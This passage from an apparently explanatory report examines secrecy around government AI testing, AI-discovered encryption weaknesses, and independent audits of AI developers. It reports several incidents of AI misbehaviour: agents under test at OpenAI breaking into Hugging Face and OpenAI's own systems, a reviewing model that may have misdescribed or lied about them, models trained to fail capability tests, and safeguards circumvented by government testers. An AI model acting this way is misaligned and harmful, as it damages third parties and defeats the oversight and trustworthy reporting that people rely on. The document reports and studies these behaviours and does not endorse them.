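Publishing a test also makes it less accurate. Developers can train a model on the questions, either deliberately or because the questions appear in text copied from the internet, and the model's score then overstates its ability. A developer that wants to avoid the "covered" label can also train the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping its general skill. Secrecy can therefore give insiders a more accurate estimate of a model's ability while giving outsiders a less accurate one.

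These arguments are stronger for hiding the test questions than for hiding everything else. Exam boards keep questions secret until the day of the exam, but publish the syllabus and usually the results. A published pass mark might tempt developers to stop just below it. Thieves could use a published verdict to learn which model is worth stealing, although they can often learn that already from the developer's publicity.

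Officials who want to hide the threshold have a reason to hide the verdicts, because outsiders can test released models themselves. If outsiders learned that every model scoring above 70 on some public hacking benchmark was covered and that none below 60 was, they would know roughly where the NSA had drawn the line. But hiding the verdicts also keeps outsiders from using the same comparison to check whether the NSA treats companies equally.

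It is much harder to see why the framework itself should be secret. Knowing who may use a model during the review, or how a company becomes a trusted partner, would not help anyone attack a computer. Confidentiality may encourage companies to hand over their models, but officials could protect each company's information without hiding the rules that apply to all of them.

### The critics' case

Hickok, who runs an advocacy group called the Center for AI and Digital Policy, compares the order with American rules for drugs, vehicles and environmental permits. Officials in those fields publish at least some criteria, take public comments or keep records that courts and journalists can later examine. She mainly objects that smaller companies, researchers and journalists can't know how the NSA set its threshold or whether the agency applies it consistently. The order doesn't require officials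 to give Congress an unclassified summary.

She also wrote that nobody could obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. The order doesn't suspend the Freedom of Information Act, but Protect Democracy's lawsuit has so far turned out close to what she expected. Congress is in a somewhat better position than she implies, because its intelligence committees oversee the NSA and can ask for classified results, although their members would still have trouble explaining those results to voters.

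Other critics worry about favouritism. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and smaller laboratories fear that the large ones will shape the rules to suit themselves. Deana El-Mallawany, a lawyer for Protect Democracy, told Marcus that secret criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for mistakes that openness would prevent. None of this shows that officials have favoured anyone, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to prove favouritism or to believe an official who honestly denies it.

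Outsiders have also been losing a source of information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit of the Commerce Department, tests models before release and, according to Gizmodo, has shared information about their capabilities with the public. Within days of the order, Hickok writes, news emerged that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If CAISI complied, outsiders lost a government assessment of abilities they could otherwise learn about mainly from the companies selling the models.

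The administration may have mixed motives. It wants Americans to build and use more AI, and the order warns against "overly burdensome regulation". The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position in the 1950s, when it ran nuclear tests and also told the public how safe they were. Given that precedent, outsiders have a reason to expect reassurance when the government does speak. But the June suspension alarmed customers and embarrassed a leading American company, so officials don't always downplay the danger.

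Senators proposed a compromise in August. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks the administration for an unclassified explanation of the standards it uses to restrict models, with anything sensitive in a classified annex. That would keep the benchmark's questions secret while letting outsiders rule out some of the things a restriction could mean.

### When a test score is itself dangerous

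In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons, an older case of government testing whose results never became public. The case for secrecy is stronger for nuclear weapons than for hacking. An attacker can test a model's hacking advice by trying it, but someone who asks how to build a nuclear weapon has no easy way to check the answer, so a tester who marks it right or wrong gives away a secret.

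Even an overall score could help a would-be bomb-maker by showing how far to trust a model's answers. Suppose a weapon design depends on ten of them. A bomb-maker who thinks each has an even chance of being right will put the chance that the whole design is right at about one in a thousand, and will probably not bother. If the government announced that the model was right 95 percent of the time, that estimate would rise to about 60 percent, even though the model was no more capable than before.

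The government could safely announce that a model had scored low, which would reassure the public and discourage the bomb-maker. But if it announced only low scores, people would infer from its silence about another model that the model had scored high. This is Grossman's unravelling argument again, and officials can prevent the inference only by withholding all the results.

Independent testers can't easily fill this gap. Britain's AI Security Institute could publish Mythos's success rate on hacking tasks, but few people outside governments know enough about weapon design to grade a nuclear test, and those who do may not discuss the answers. Outsiders know that Anthropic kept selling Claude after the tests and later added its nuclear classifier. That would make sense if Claude's answers revealed little about weapon design and Anthropic was preparing for later models, or if they revealed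 a worrying amount and Anthropic thought a classifier would be enough. The uncertainty matters less than it would for hacking, because a bomb-maker with a correct design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

### Could an AI's answer be "born secret"?

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons can be Restricted Data even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the same could be true of an AI model's output. If a model combined facts from public sources into working instructions for a bomb, its answer might count as Restricted Data from the moment the model produced it.

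The Act punishes people who communicate such data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. It also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the law. Zhang and Henderson think the consequences would depend on how a company distributes its model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. If anyone can download the model and extract the information, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) might be secret too. The government could then try to block the release, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

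A developer's own warnings could be used against it. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that advanced models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson suggest that such statements would help the government show that a developer had reason to believe its model could cause harm. If courts agreed, a cautious company lawyer might advise against publishing warnings. Independent researchers who got a model to reveal a weapon design and published the evidence might be breaking the law. Outsiders would then hear less about nuclear risks from the people best able to find them.

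The argument is far from settled. Congress wrote the Act for people who pass on secrets, and a court would have to decide who "communicates" when a customer asks a question and a machine answers it. A developer that had tried hard to filter out dangerous answers would have a good defence. A ban on publishing would also raise a serious free-speech question, and the main case on it ended before a higher court could rule.

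### The Progressive case

In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from published material and interviews. The government sued to stop the article. It accepted that much of the science was public, but argued that presenting certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, reluctantly issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred publication.

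Officials normally refuse to say whether a published claim about nuclear weapons is accurate, but to win the injunction they had to tell a court that Morland's article was accurate enough to be dangerous. Suppose a foreign weapons scientist had given the article a 10 percent chance of being broadly right. If the government would sue over half of accurate articles and only one in a hundred inaccurate ones, news of the lawsuit should have raised that estimate to about 85 percent.

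The lawsuit also attracted other amateurs, including Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons. He set out much of the same design in a letter, which a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. Morland then had to print corrections because he had got some of the physics wrong. The lawsuit had confirmed that he was close to the secret but had not revealed which details were wrong.

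Officials who publicly restrict an AI model can confirm a danger in the same way. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June, it showed every foreign intelligence service that the US government took the models' abilities seriously. A private request to delay an unreleased model avoids this. That may be part of the reason for the secrecy that puzzled VandeHei, and it is a respectable reason. But it also means that outsiders are least likely to hear about government interventions that come early enough to prevent harm.

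## What did the encryption warnings of December 2026 show?

Most of the encryption that protects websites, bank transfers and software updates depends on mathematical problems that seem too hard to solve in any reasonable time. Nobody has proved that they are that hard, so a new idea can weaken a system that has worked for decades. In 2026, unreleased AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI found such weaknesses. The companies and the US government then had to decide how much to tell everyone else.

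### From private reports to public warnings

That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, they had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei was unsure whether all three had agreed, but two people told Reuters that they had. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November.

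Some outsiders guessed roughly what was happening. On 9 September, Pimpale's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) warned that AI mathematics might break the encryption behind private messaging and web browsing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later wrote that the AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and predicted that some would break systems in use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) suggests that much of the early talk came from people who misread Aaronson's remark. By late November, there were rumours that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Some solutions to P versus NP could undermine most encryption.

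On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the leading "post-quantum" standards. Those standards are meant to resist quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone built one large enough. The papers included a theoretical attack on some lattice systems.

The official warnings followed on 2 December. The NSA called for faster encryption upgrades and said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use. Eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA issued a much calmer joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the NSA had not named the AI companies or the algorithms,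 or said whether the discoveries went beyond those already public.

On Thursday the Financial Times reported that the warning, which many readers had assumed was about Monday's papers, came from other findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the Centre also said the discovery concerned other algorithms currently in use.

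The two companies confirmed this on Saturday 5 December in a joint statement, which the White House promoted. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as an attempt to calm people after a week of mixed messages. The paper's title comes from an unnamed US official's reassurance. VandeHei's account of the secret talks appeared the day after the statement, and Reuters reported that the NSA was considering lasting restrictions on this kind of research.

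### Two descriptions of the same discoveries

The NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The joint statement, which the NSA also signed, said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes both.

The two can be reconciled. The joint statement denied that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so there could still be an immediate threat to a few targets or a widespread one in a few years. On Saturday the companies went somewhat further, saying the weaknesses were not "an immediate threat to the public". But a foreign spy agency that could read only a few military networks might not count as a threat to the public.

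The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later, which was a reason for urgency that didn't apply to most people. Suppose an encryption system will fail in ten years. A message recorded today could then reveal the identity of a spy that must stay secret for 20 years, but a payment card number recorded today would be useless by then if the card expires in four years. Officials could therefore correctly tell the owners of secret networks to hurry and the public not to panic.

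Even the urgency was ambiguous, because the NSA might have issued a reminder anyway. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) points out that operators of national security systems faced a deadline on 1 January. But VandeHei's sources said the private reports had led the agency to issue its warning sooner than even the companies expected. Readers on 2 December could not have known how much of the notice was routine.

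### What the companies disclosed

By the evening of 5 December, outsiders had official answers to some of the obvious questions.

| Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses exist in some cryptography that protects the internet | Which algorithms have them |
| They lie in the mathematics and have always existed | How serious they are |
| Researchers at the two companies found them separately, using unreleased models | How the models found them, and which models |
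| The companies reported them "promptly" to the government | When the companies found and reported them |
| The US post-quantum standards do not share them | How much computing an attack would need |
| Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027 | Whether either company has tried a full attack |

Anthropic and OpenAI explained some of these omissions. They said they were not publishing their methods or "exact discovery timelines", and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. But without dates, outsiders cannot check whether the companies reported the weaknesses promptly. If the companies had the findings when Anthropic paused its research in October, the public waited one to two months to hear of them. If they already had them in early summer, the wait was up to about five months, though the summer conversations may have been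 about general progress rather than these particular weaknesses.

The migration date may be the most informative thing Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed. Under a presidential order from June, federal agencies have until 2035 to finish changing their encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Google had chosen 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had moved their own deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027, and that critical systems would finish earlier. Replacing encryption in a hurry is expensive, so this suggests that people who knew the details took the danger seriously. It doesn't show that they expect an attack in 2027, because both companies are unusually attractive targets and would want a wide margin of safety.

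The companies also did not say in their statement that they had halted research at the NSA's request, although newspapers had already reported this. They explained why they test models' cryptographic skills and said they were adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention the belief that VandeHei's sources attributed to them, that they could plausibly break encryption by spending enough on computing. That belief is consistent with there being no immediate threat, but a reader who saw only the statement would probably have pictured a milder situation.

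### Reading the clues

The NSA's technical guidance gave outsiders something to interpret. In it, the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that are common in websites, software signatures and cryptocurrencies, but recommended no changes to the lattice standards. For systems that can't yet change, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

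The NSA's guidance is better evidence that large RSA keys are safe for now than that the methods on the removal list are weak. The agency would hardly recommend large RSA keys as a stopgap if it thought an enemy could break them. But it had an ordinary reason to want the listed methods gone, since the government had never approved them for national security systems. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not say anyone has broken or weakened the listed methods.

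Cryptocurrency developers had to act on similar guesses. Stone (2026), in *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning*, reports that the Solana and Zcash networks sped up their planned upgrades. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the second-largest cryptocurrency, declared a mathematical component called BN254 insecure and told users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, to withdraw their money, according to Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*.

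Cryptographers had known for about ten years that BN254 had a thinner safety margin than its designers intended, so a cautious developer might have abandoned it after any general warning. Even so, the advice could easily look like a leak about which algorithms the AI companies had weakened. When outsiders act on a guess, other outsiders can mistake the action for fresh evidence, just as five news reports based on one source can look like five confirmations.

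### What moved the markets?

Bitcoin fell about 13 percent on Thursday 3 December, to as low as $50,926, its lowest price since August 2024. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) adds that exchanges closed more than $2.2 billion of cryptocurrency bets in 24 hours. Exchanges do this automatically when traders who have borrowed money lose too much, and the forced sales push prices down further. About 20 million bitcoins exist, so the day's fall cut their total value by roughly $150 billion.

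The warning never mentioned bitcoin, but owners prove that coins are theirs with digital signatures, and someone who could forge the signatures could steal the coins. James Butterfill of CoinShares, an investment company, thought fears about cryptography were driving the selling "in significant part". Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026) cites two other causes, the movement of coins from wallets that had been dormant since bitcoin's early years and renewed talk of higher US interest rates. Bitcoin had also been falling for months. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, puts the total loss since the previous year's peak at almost $1.5 trillion, about ten times the loss on 3 December.

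Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply that week, while those of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Strategy, a large holder of bitcoin, fell. Scott (2026), in *NSA Quantum Warning Sparks Cybersecurity Surge*, calls the move one of the sharpest one-day shifts in recent memory. The rise in security shares is good evidence that the warning mattered, because talk of higher interest rates would normally have pushed them down. The fall in Coinbase and Strategy adds little evidence, since both companies lose money when bitcoin falls for any reason.

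The fall in bitcoin's price could give a rough estimate of how likely traders thought a break in its cryptography was. Suppose they believed a break would make the coins worthless, and had previously ignored the possibility. If nothing else had changed, a 13 percent fall would mean that they now put the chance of a break at 13 percent. If other news and forced sales caused half the fall, their estimate would be about 6 or 7 percent. Either figure would be higher if traders expected bitcoin to keep some of its value after a break.

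None of these numbers is obviously absurd, so the fall is hard to call a panic. Traders did not know whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin, or whether its developers could replace the signatures in time. Gautam Chhugani, a financial analyst whom Tangermann quotes, called the price "a prediction market" on whether the developers could. If it was, most of the traders were outsiders, so the price was only as good as the public evidence.

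### Two findings that Anthropic published

Anthropic had published other cryptographic discoveries. On 28 July it announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for post-quantum digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had studied HAWK for two years without finding the attack, while the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

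The lattice papers of 30 November dealt with systems that people had begun to use. Before publishing the work, Anthropic showed it to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of independent cryptographers. The panel found that the attack would need far more computing than existing attacks that were already impractical. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser explained that the attack needs an enormous quantum computer, does not help ordinary computers, and applies only to lattices with a particular structure (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser, 2026).

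| Finding | Did people rely on the affected systems? | What outsiders could examine | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | no | the attack | the designers withdrew HAWK within a day |
| Lattices, 30 November | yes, but the attack is impractical | the papers and proofs | alarm, then a reassuring expert review |
| Undisclosed weaknesses, 2 December | yes | almost nothing | heavy selling of bitcoin, guesses about the algorithms |

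HAWK's quiet reception was probably due more to low stakes than to openness. Nobody had deployed the scheme, so no money or messages depended on it. Even if Anthropic had announced only that its model had broken an unnamed candidate standard, most people would have had little to fear.

The lattice papers are a better test of openness, although they caused alarm at first. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, writes that the announcement left people feeling that cryptography could soon collapse. Security experts criticised Anthropic for the alarm, noting that useful quantum computers were years away. Because they could read the papers, these critics could say exactly why the alarm was exaggerated. Coinbase told its customers that the attack did not affect the signatures that bitcoin and Ethereum use. After the NSA's warning, no outside expert could give such an assurance,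 because none of them knew which algorithms were weak.

Openness therefore seems to have shortened the lattice scare, though it didn't prevent it. It would not necessarily have calmed people on 2 December. If the hidden weaknesses are serious, publishing them might have made bitcoin fall further, and with good reason.

### The case for naming the algorithms

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thought AI was unlikely to break existing cryptographic algorithms completely. In EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems*, he says some systems may instead lose part of their safety margin and need longer keys, which would make them slower. But Halvorsen reports that Buterin was no longer comfortable with the safety of the signatures of Ethereum's validators, the computers that confirm its transactions.

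Buterin's distinction is a strong argument for disclosing which algorithms are affected and by how much, because "weakness" covers a wide range of severity. Suppose the best known attack on a system takes 2^128 steps, and an attacker has a billion machines that each perform a billion steps a second. If a new method cuts the work to 2^98 steps, the attack still takes about 10,000 years. At 2^64 steps, it takes about 18 seconds. An official could truthfully describe both as discoveries that affect the security of a system in use. Longer keys could reasonably fix the smaller weakness, but a complete break would force everyone to abandon the algorithm.

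Naming the algorithm would also help defenders decide what to replace first. Suppose a company uses five algorithms and can replace one every three months. If it knows which one is weak, it will be safe after three months. If it doesn't know and replaces them in random order, it will be safe after nine months on average, and it might also spend money replacing four sound algorithms.

### The case for withholding

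The same information would help an attacker who has to choose which of five algorithms to attack. Knowing that a weakness exists is valuable, as knowing that an atomic bomb could be built was after Hiroshima. Knowing where the weakness lies is much more valuable, because a rival laboratory could direct its own models at the right problem. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third group with a good enough model could find them too.

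Defenders usually need years to replace encryption, especially when it is built into equipment. An attacker who knew where to look might need only months to break it, so naming the algorithms now could expose many systems before their owners can repair them. Officials could still advise owners to move to the post-quantum standards, which do not share the weaknesses and are the right long-term repair whichever algorithm is affected.

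That advice works less well for people who can't move soon. They need to know whether a longer key will protect them in the meantime. Moving is especially hard for cryptocurrency users, because the people who run a network have to agree on an upgrade and no agency can order it.

Secrecy may also fail before the repairs are finished. Some estimates reported to Reuters put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. In Mowshowitz's *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026), the investor Nic Carter expects Chinese models to make the same discoveries in six to nine months, and Mowshowitz guesses about a year. Even a year's delay would end long before the government's 2030 deadline for important systems. Withholding the details gives the fastest defenders time to switch, but many others will still be using the old encryption when a competitor catches up.

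Outsiders may also wonder whether the NSA wants to exploit the weakness, since it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and a flaw that other countries haven't repaired could be very useful to it. The agency's public call for a faster move to encryption without the weakness suggests that this wasn't its main aim, because it could have stayed silent.

### Should the research stop?

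Goldwasser accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, particularly when people need time to repair their systems, but she objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, so less research means weaker grounds for trust. She also doubts that a few companies or one country can keep mathematical discoveries to themselves. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, but she has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting it.

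Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, although both had reportedly stopped the research by then. They may have been disagreeing with the government as openly as they felt they could. But Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

The NSA is considering more permanent rules. According to Geo News, these could require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at important results. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. One source said that officials might classify foreign cryptographers' work and bar them from reading it. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think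 research controls would harm national security. The US tried to control strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually gave up, partly because people abroad could write the same software.

Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to the government. He argues that states can restrict this kind of mathematics in practice, and that somebody has to decide how the research proceeds. He thinks a pause could gain between a few months and two years. But he also points out that with a pause, the companies will no longer know what their models could break. Their general models will keep improving, so a thief or a less careful developer may find the next weakness before they do.

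A pause also changes what outsiders should infer from silence. If the companies were still searching and had promised to report what they found, a year without reports would be modest evidence that the remaining encryption was sound. During a pause, outsiders should expect no reports whether or not the encryption is sound.

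## Can auditors with secret access inform the public?

Before Anthropic published its lattice papers in November 2026, it showed the work to a panel of independent cryptographers, who told the public that the attack was impractical. They acted as cleared auditors, independent examiners who may see secret or proprietary evidence and report their conclusions to people who may not. The public had no such panel for the undisclosed weaknesses that the NSA announced two days later.

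Outsiders can't check either the company's evidence or an auditor's, but the auditor usually has less reason than the company to mislead them. How useful its report is depends on what the auditor is allowed to see, who chooses and pays it, who can edit the report, how much of the report is made public, and whether the public knows about the audit in advance.

### The terms of an audit

An auditor who sees only a company's own risk report can find weak reasoning but will probably miss a test result that the company left out. One who can run the model, search internal records and question staff has a much better chance of finding it. But everyone with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

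Who pays an auditor matters because an auditor who displeases a client may lose that client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true levels were well above it. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment. It would also be harder to repeat in AI, where nobody can check an auditor's verdict with a simple physical measurement.

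A company that shows an auditor its trade secrets will want the right to remove them from the report. That right is much narrower than a right to change the conclusions or block publication. A company with a veto may never need to use it, because an auditor who knows about it may soften the report in advance.

### What a missing report reveals

Suppose, as before, that 20 percent of new models are dangerous, and that an auditor correctly classifies 90 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the auditor clears 20 of the 200 dangerous ones and 720 of the 800 harmless ones. A published all-clear therefore lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 3 percent. The other 260 models get adverse reports, and 180 of them are dangerous, so a published adverse report raises the probability to about 69 percent.

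Now suppose companies publish every all-clear but suppress 80 percent of adverse reports. If outsiders know that an audit took place and no report appears, they can infer that the report was adverse. The probability then rises to 69 percent, the same as if the company had published the report, so suppressing it gains the company nothing when outsiders are paying attention.

Suppressing an audit's findings works much better if nobody knows about the audit. If companies secretly audit one model in ten, almost all models with no published findings were never audited, so the lack of findings raises the probability that a model has dangerous capabilities only from 20 to 21 percent.

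| What outsiders see | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| A published all-clear | 3% |
| A published adverse report | 69% |
| Silence after an audit they knew about | 69% |
| Silence, when companies secretly audit one model in ten | 21% |

A company that can rewrite a report may do more harm than one that can only suppress it. If companies turned half of the adverse reports into all-clears, 110 of the 870 all-clears would be for dangerous models. An all-clear would then lower the probability that a model is dangerous only to about 13 percent. Honest all-clears would lose as much credibility as false ones, because the public could not tell them apart.

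A second auditor helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent all-clears would lower the probability to about 0.3 percent. If both auditors relied on the same misleading data from the company, the second all-clear would add almost nothing.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed to analyse the records.

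OpenAI chose the period that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. METR could not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The scope also excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

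Within those limits, METR questioned nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and unedited reasoning. OpenAI had at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. In its drafts, METR noted the gaps, and OpenAI invited it back twice and gave it a fuller set. METR then took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in its records for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the records covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. An outsider who reads only a company's own account of an incident cannot check for selective disclosure this way.

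METR could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents because OpenAI had blocked access to it, reportedly even for its own researchers. Most of the records were also too long to read in the time available, so METR used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to review them. Copies of Sol had taken part in the incident. METR found that Sol made errors and described the agents' conduct too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied.

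OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but had agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR stated that, apart from those quotations and any removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Fortune (2026) reported that METR's 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, so although readers got an independent account of the agents, they had to rely on OpenAI's account of how it had responded.

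METR also acknowledged that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this had affected some judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months, so it does not need OpenAI's money, but it does depend on companies for access. No company has to agree to a full investigation, which, according to The Decoder, METR thinks would require running all the models involved, seeing complete records and interviewing staff, and could take weeks or months.

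### Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025, METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic supplied the full text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly act against people's interests. It also answered more than two dozen questions. The public version had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR judged that revealing the redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought part of one passage could safely have been published.

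In the experiments on the TWA crash, people grew suspicious of redaction bars that hid nothing. Readers can't judge for themselves whether such suspicion is justified, but an auditor who has read the redacted text can tell them.

Anthropic could have vetoed the March review. But it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. The only redaction reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

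METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor examining a model that a company keeps internal has no evidence from public use.

In a review published in May, METR caught a mistake that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees in its survey believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Five had at first given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with each. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the summary was inaccurate. It also saw the questionnaire, in which the most sceptical answer available was a chance of less than 50 percent within three months, so employees who put the chance at 49 percent would have given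 the same answer as those who put it at zero.

The terms improved in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff desks, company computers and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic had no veto over their risk analysis. A few days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a lighter review METR had begun under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic removed nothing.

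Greater access brought more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The forecasters who relied on the estimate had to take much of it on trust.

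| METR's work in 2026 | What METR had access to | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Opus 4.6 report, March | the full report and answers to questions | veto or redact it |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August | six days on site and about 1,300 agent records | redact non-public information |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | ten business days with the model, plus company data | review and edit it |
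| Assessment of AI progress at Anthropic, November | extensive internal data | redact non-public information |

METR's reviewers have not endorsed everything Anthropic wrote. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, they agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Still, in March, May and November, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about catastrophic risk. Outsiders would expect this agreement if the risk was low, but also if METR shared Anthropic's blind spots.

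### Tests before release

Auditors have less time when they test a model just before its release, and as models become too capable for their tests, they have to rely more on what the company tells them. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but had too few difficult tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In September, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

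A company's answers are still useful, especially if it gives them in writing and could face consequences for lying. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI completed for GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But if an auditor's tests are too easy to reveal a danger, outsiders shouldn't treat its all-clear as 90 percent reliable. If the auditor missed half of all dangerous models, its all-clear would lower the probability of danger in the earlier example only from 20 percent to about 12 percent.

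Government institutes can use knowledge that private auditors lack, and they don't depend on companies for money. They have sometimes published unwelcome results. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before Anthropic released it that October. The American testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases, using methods that were already public.

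The American institute has since become less independent. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration had reportedly already asked them to stop publishing assessments. Such an institute may resist pressure from companies but have to keep quiet when the government wants it to.

### The White House accord

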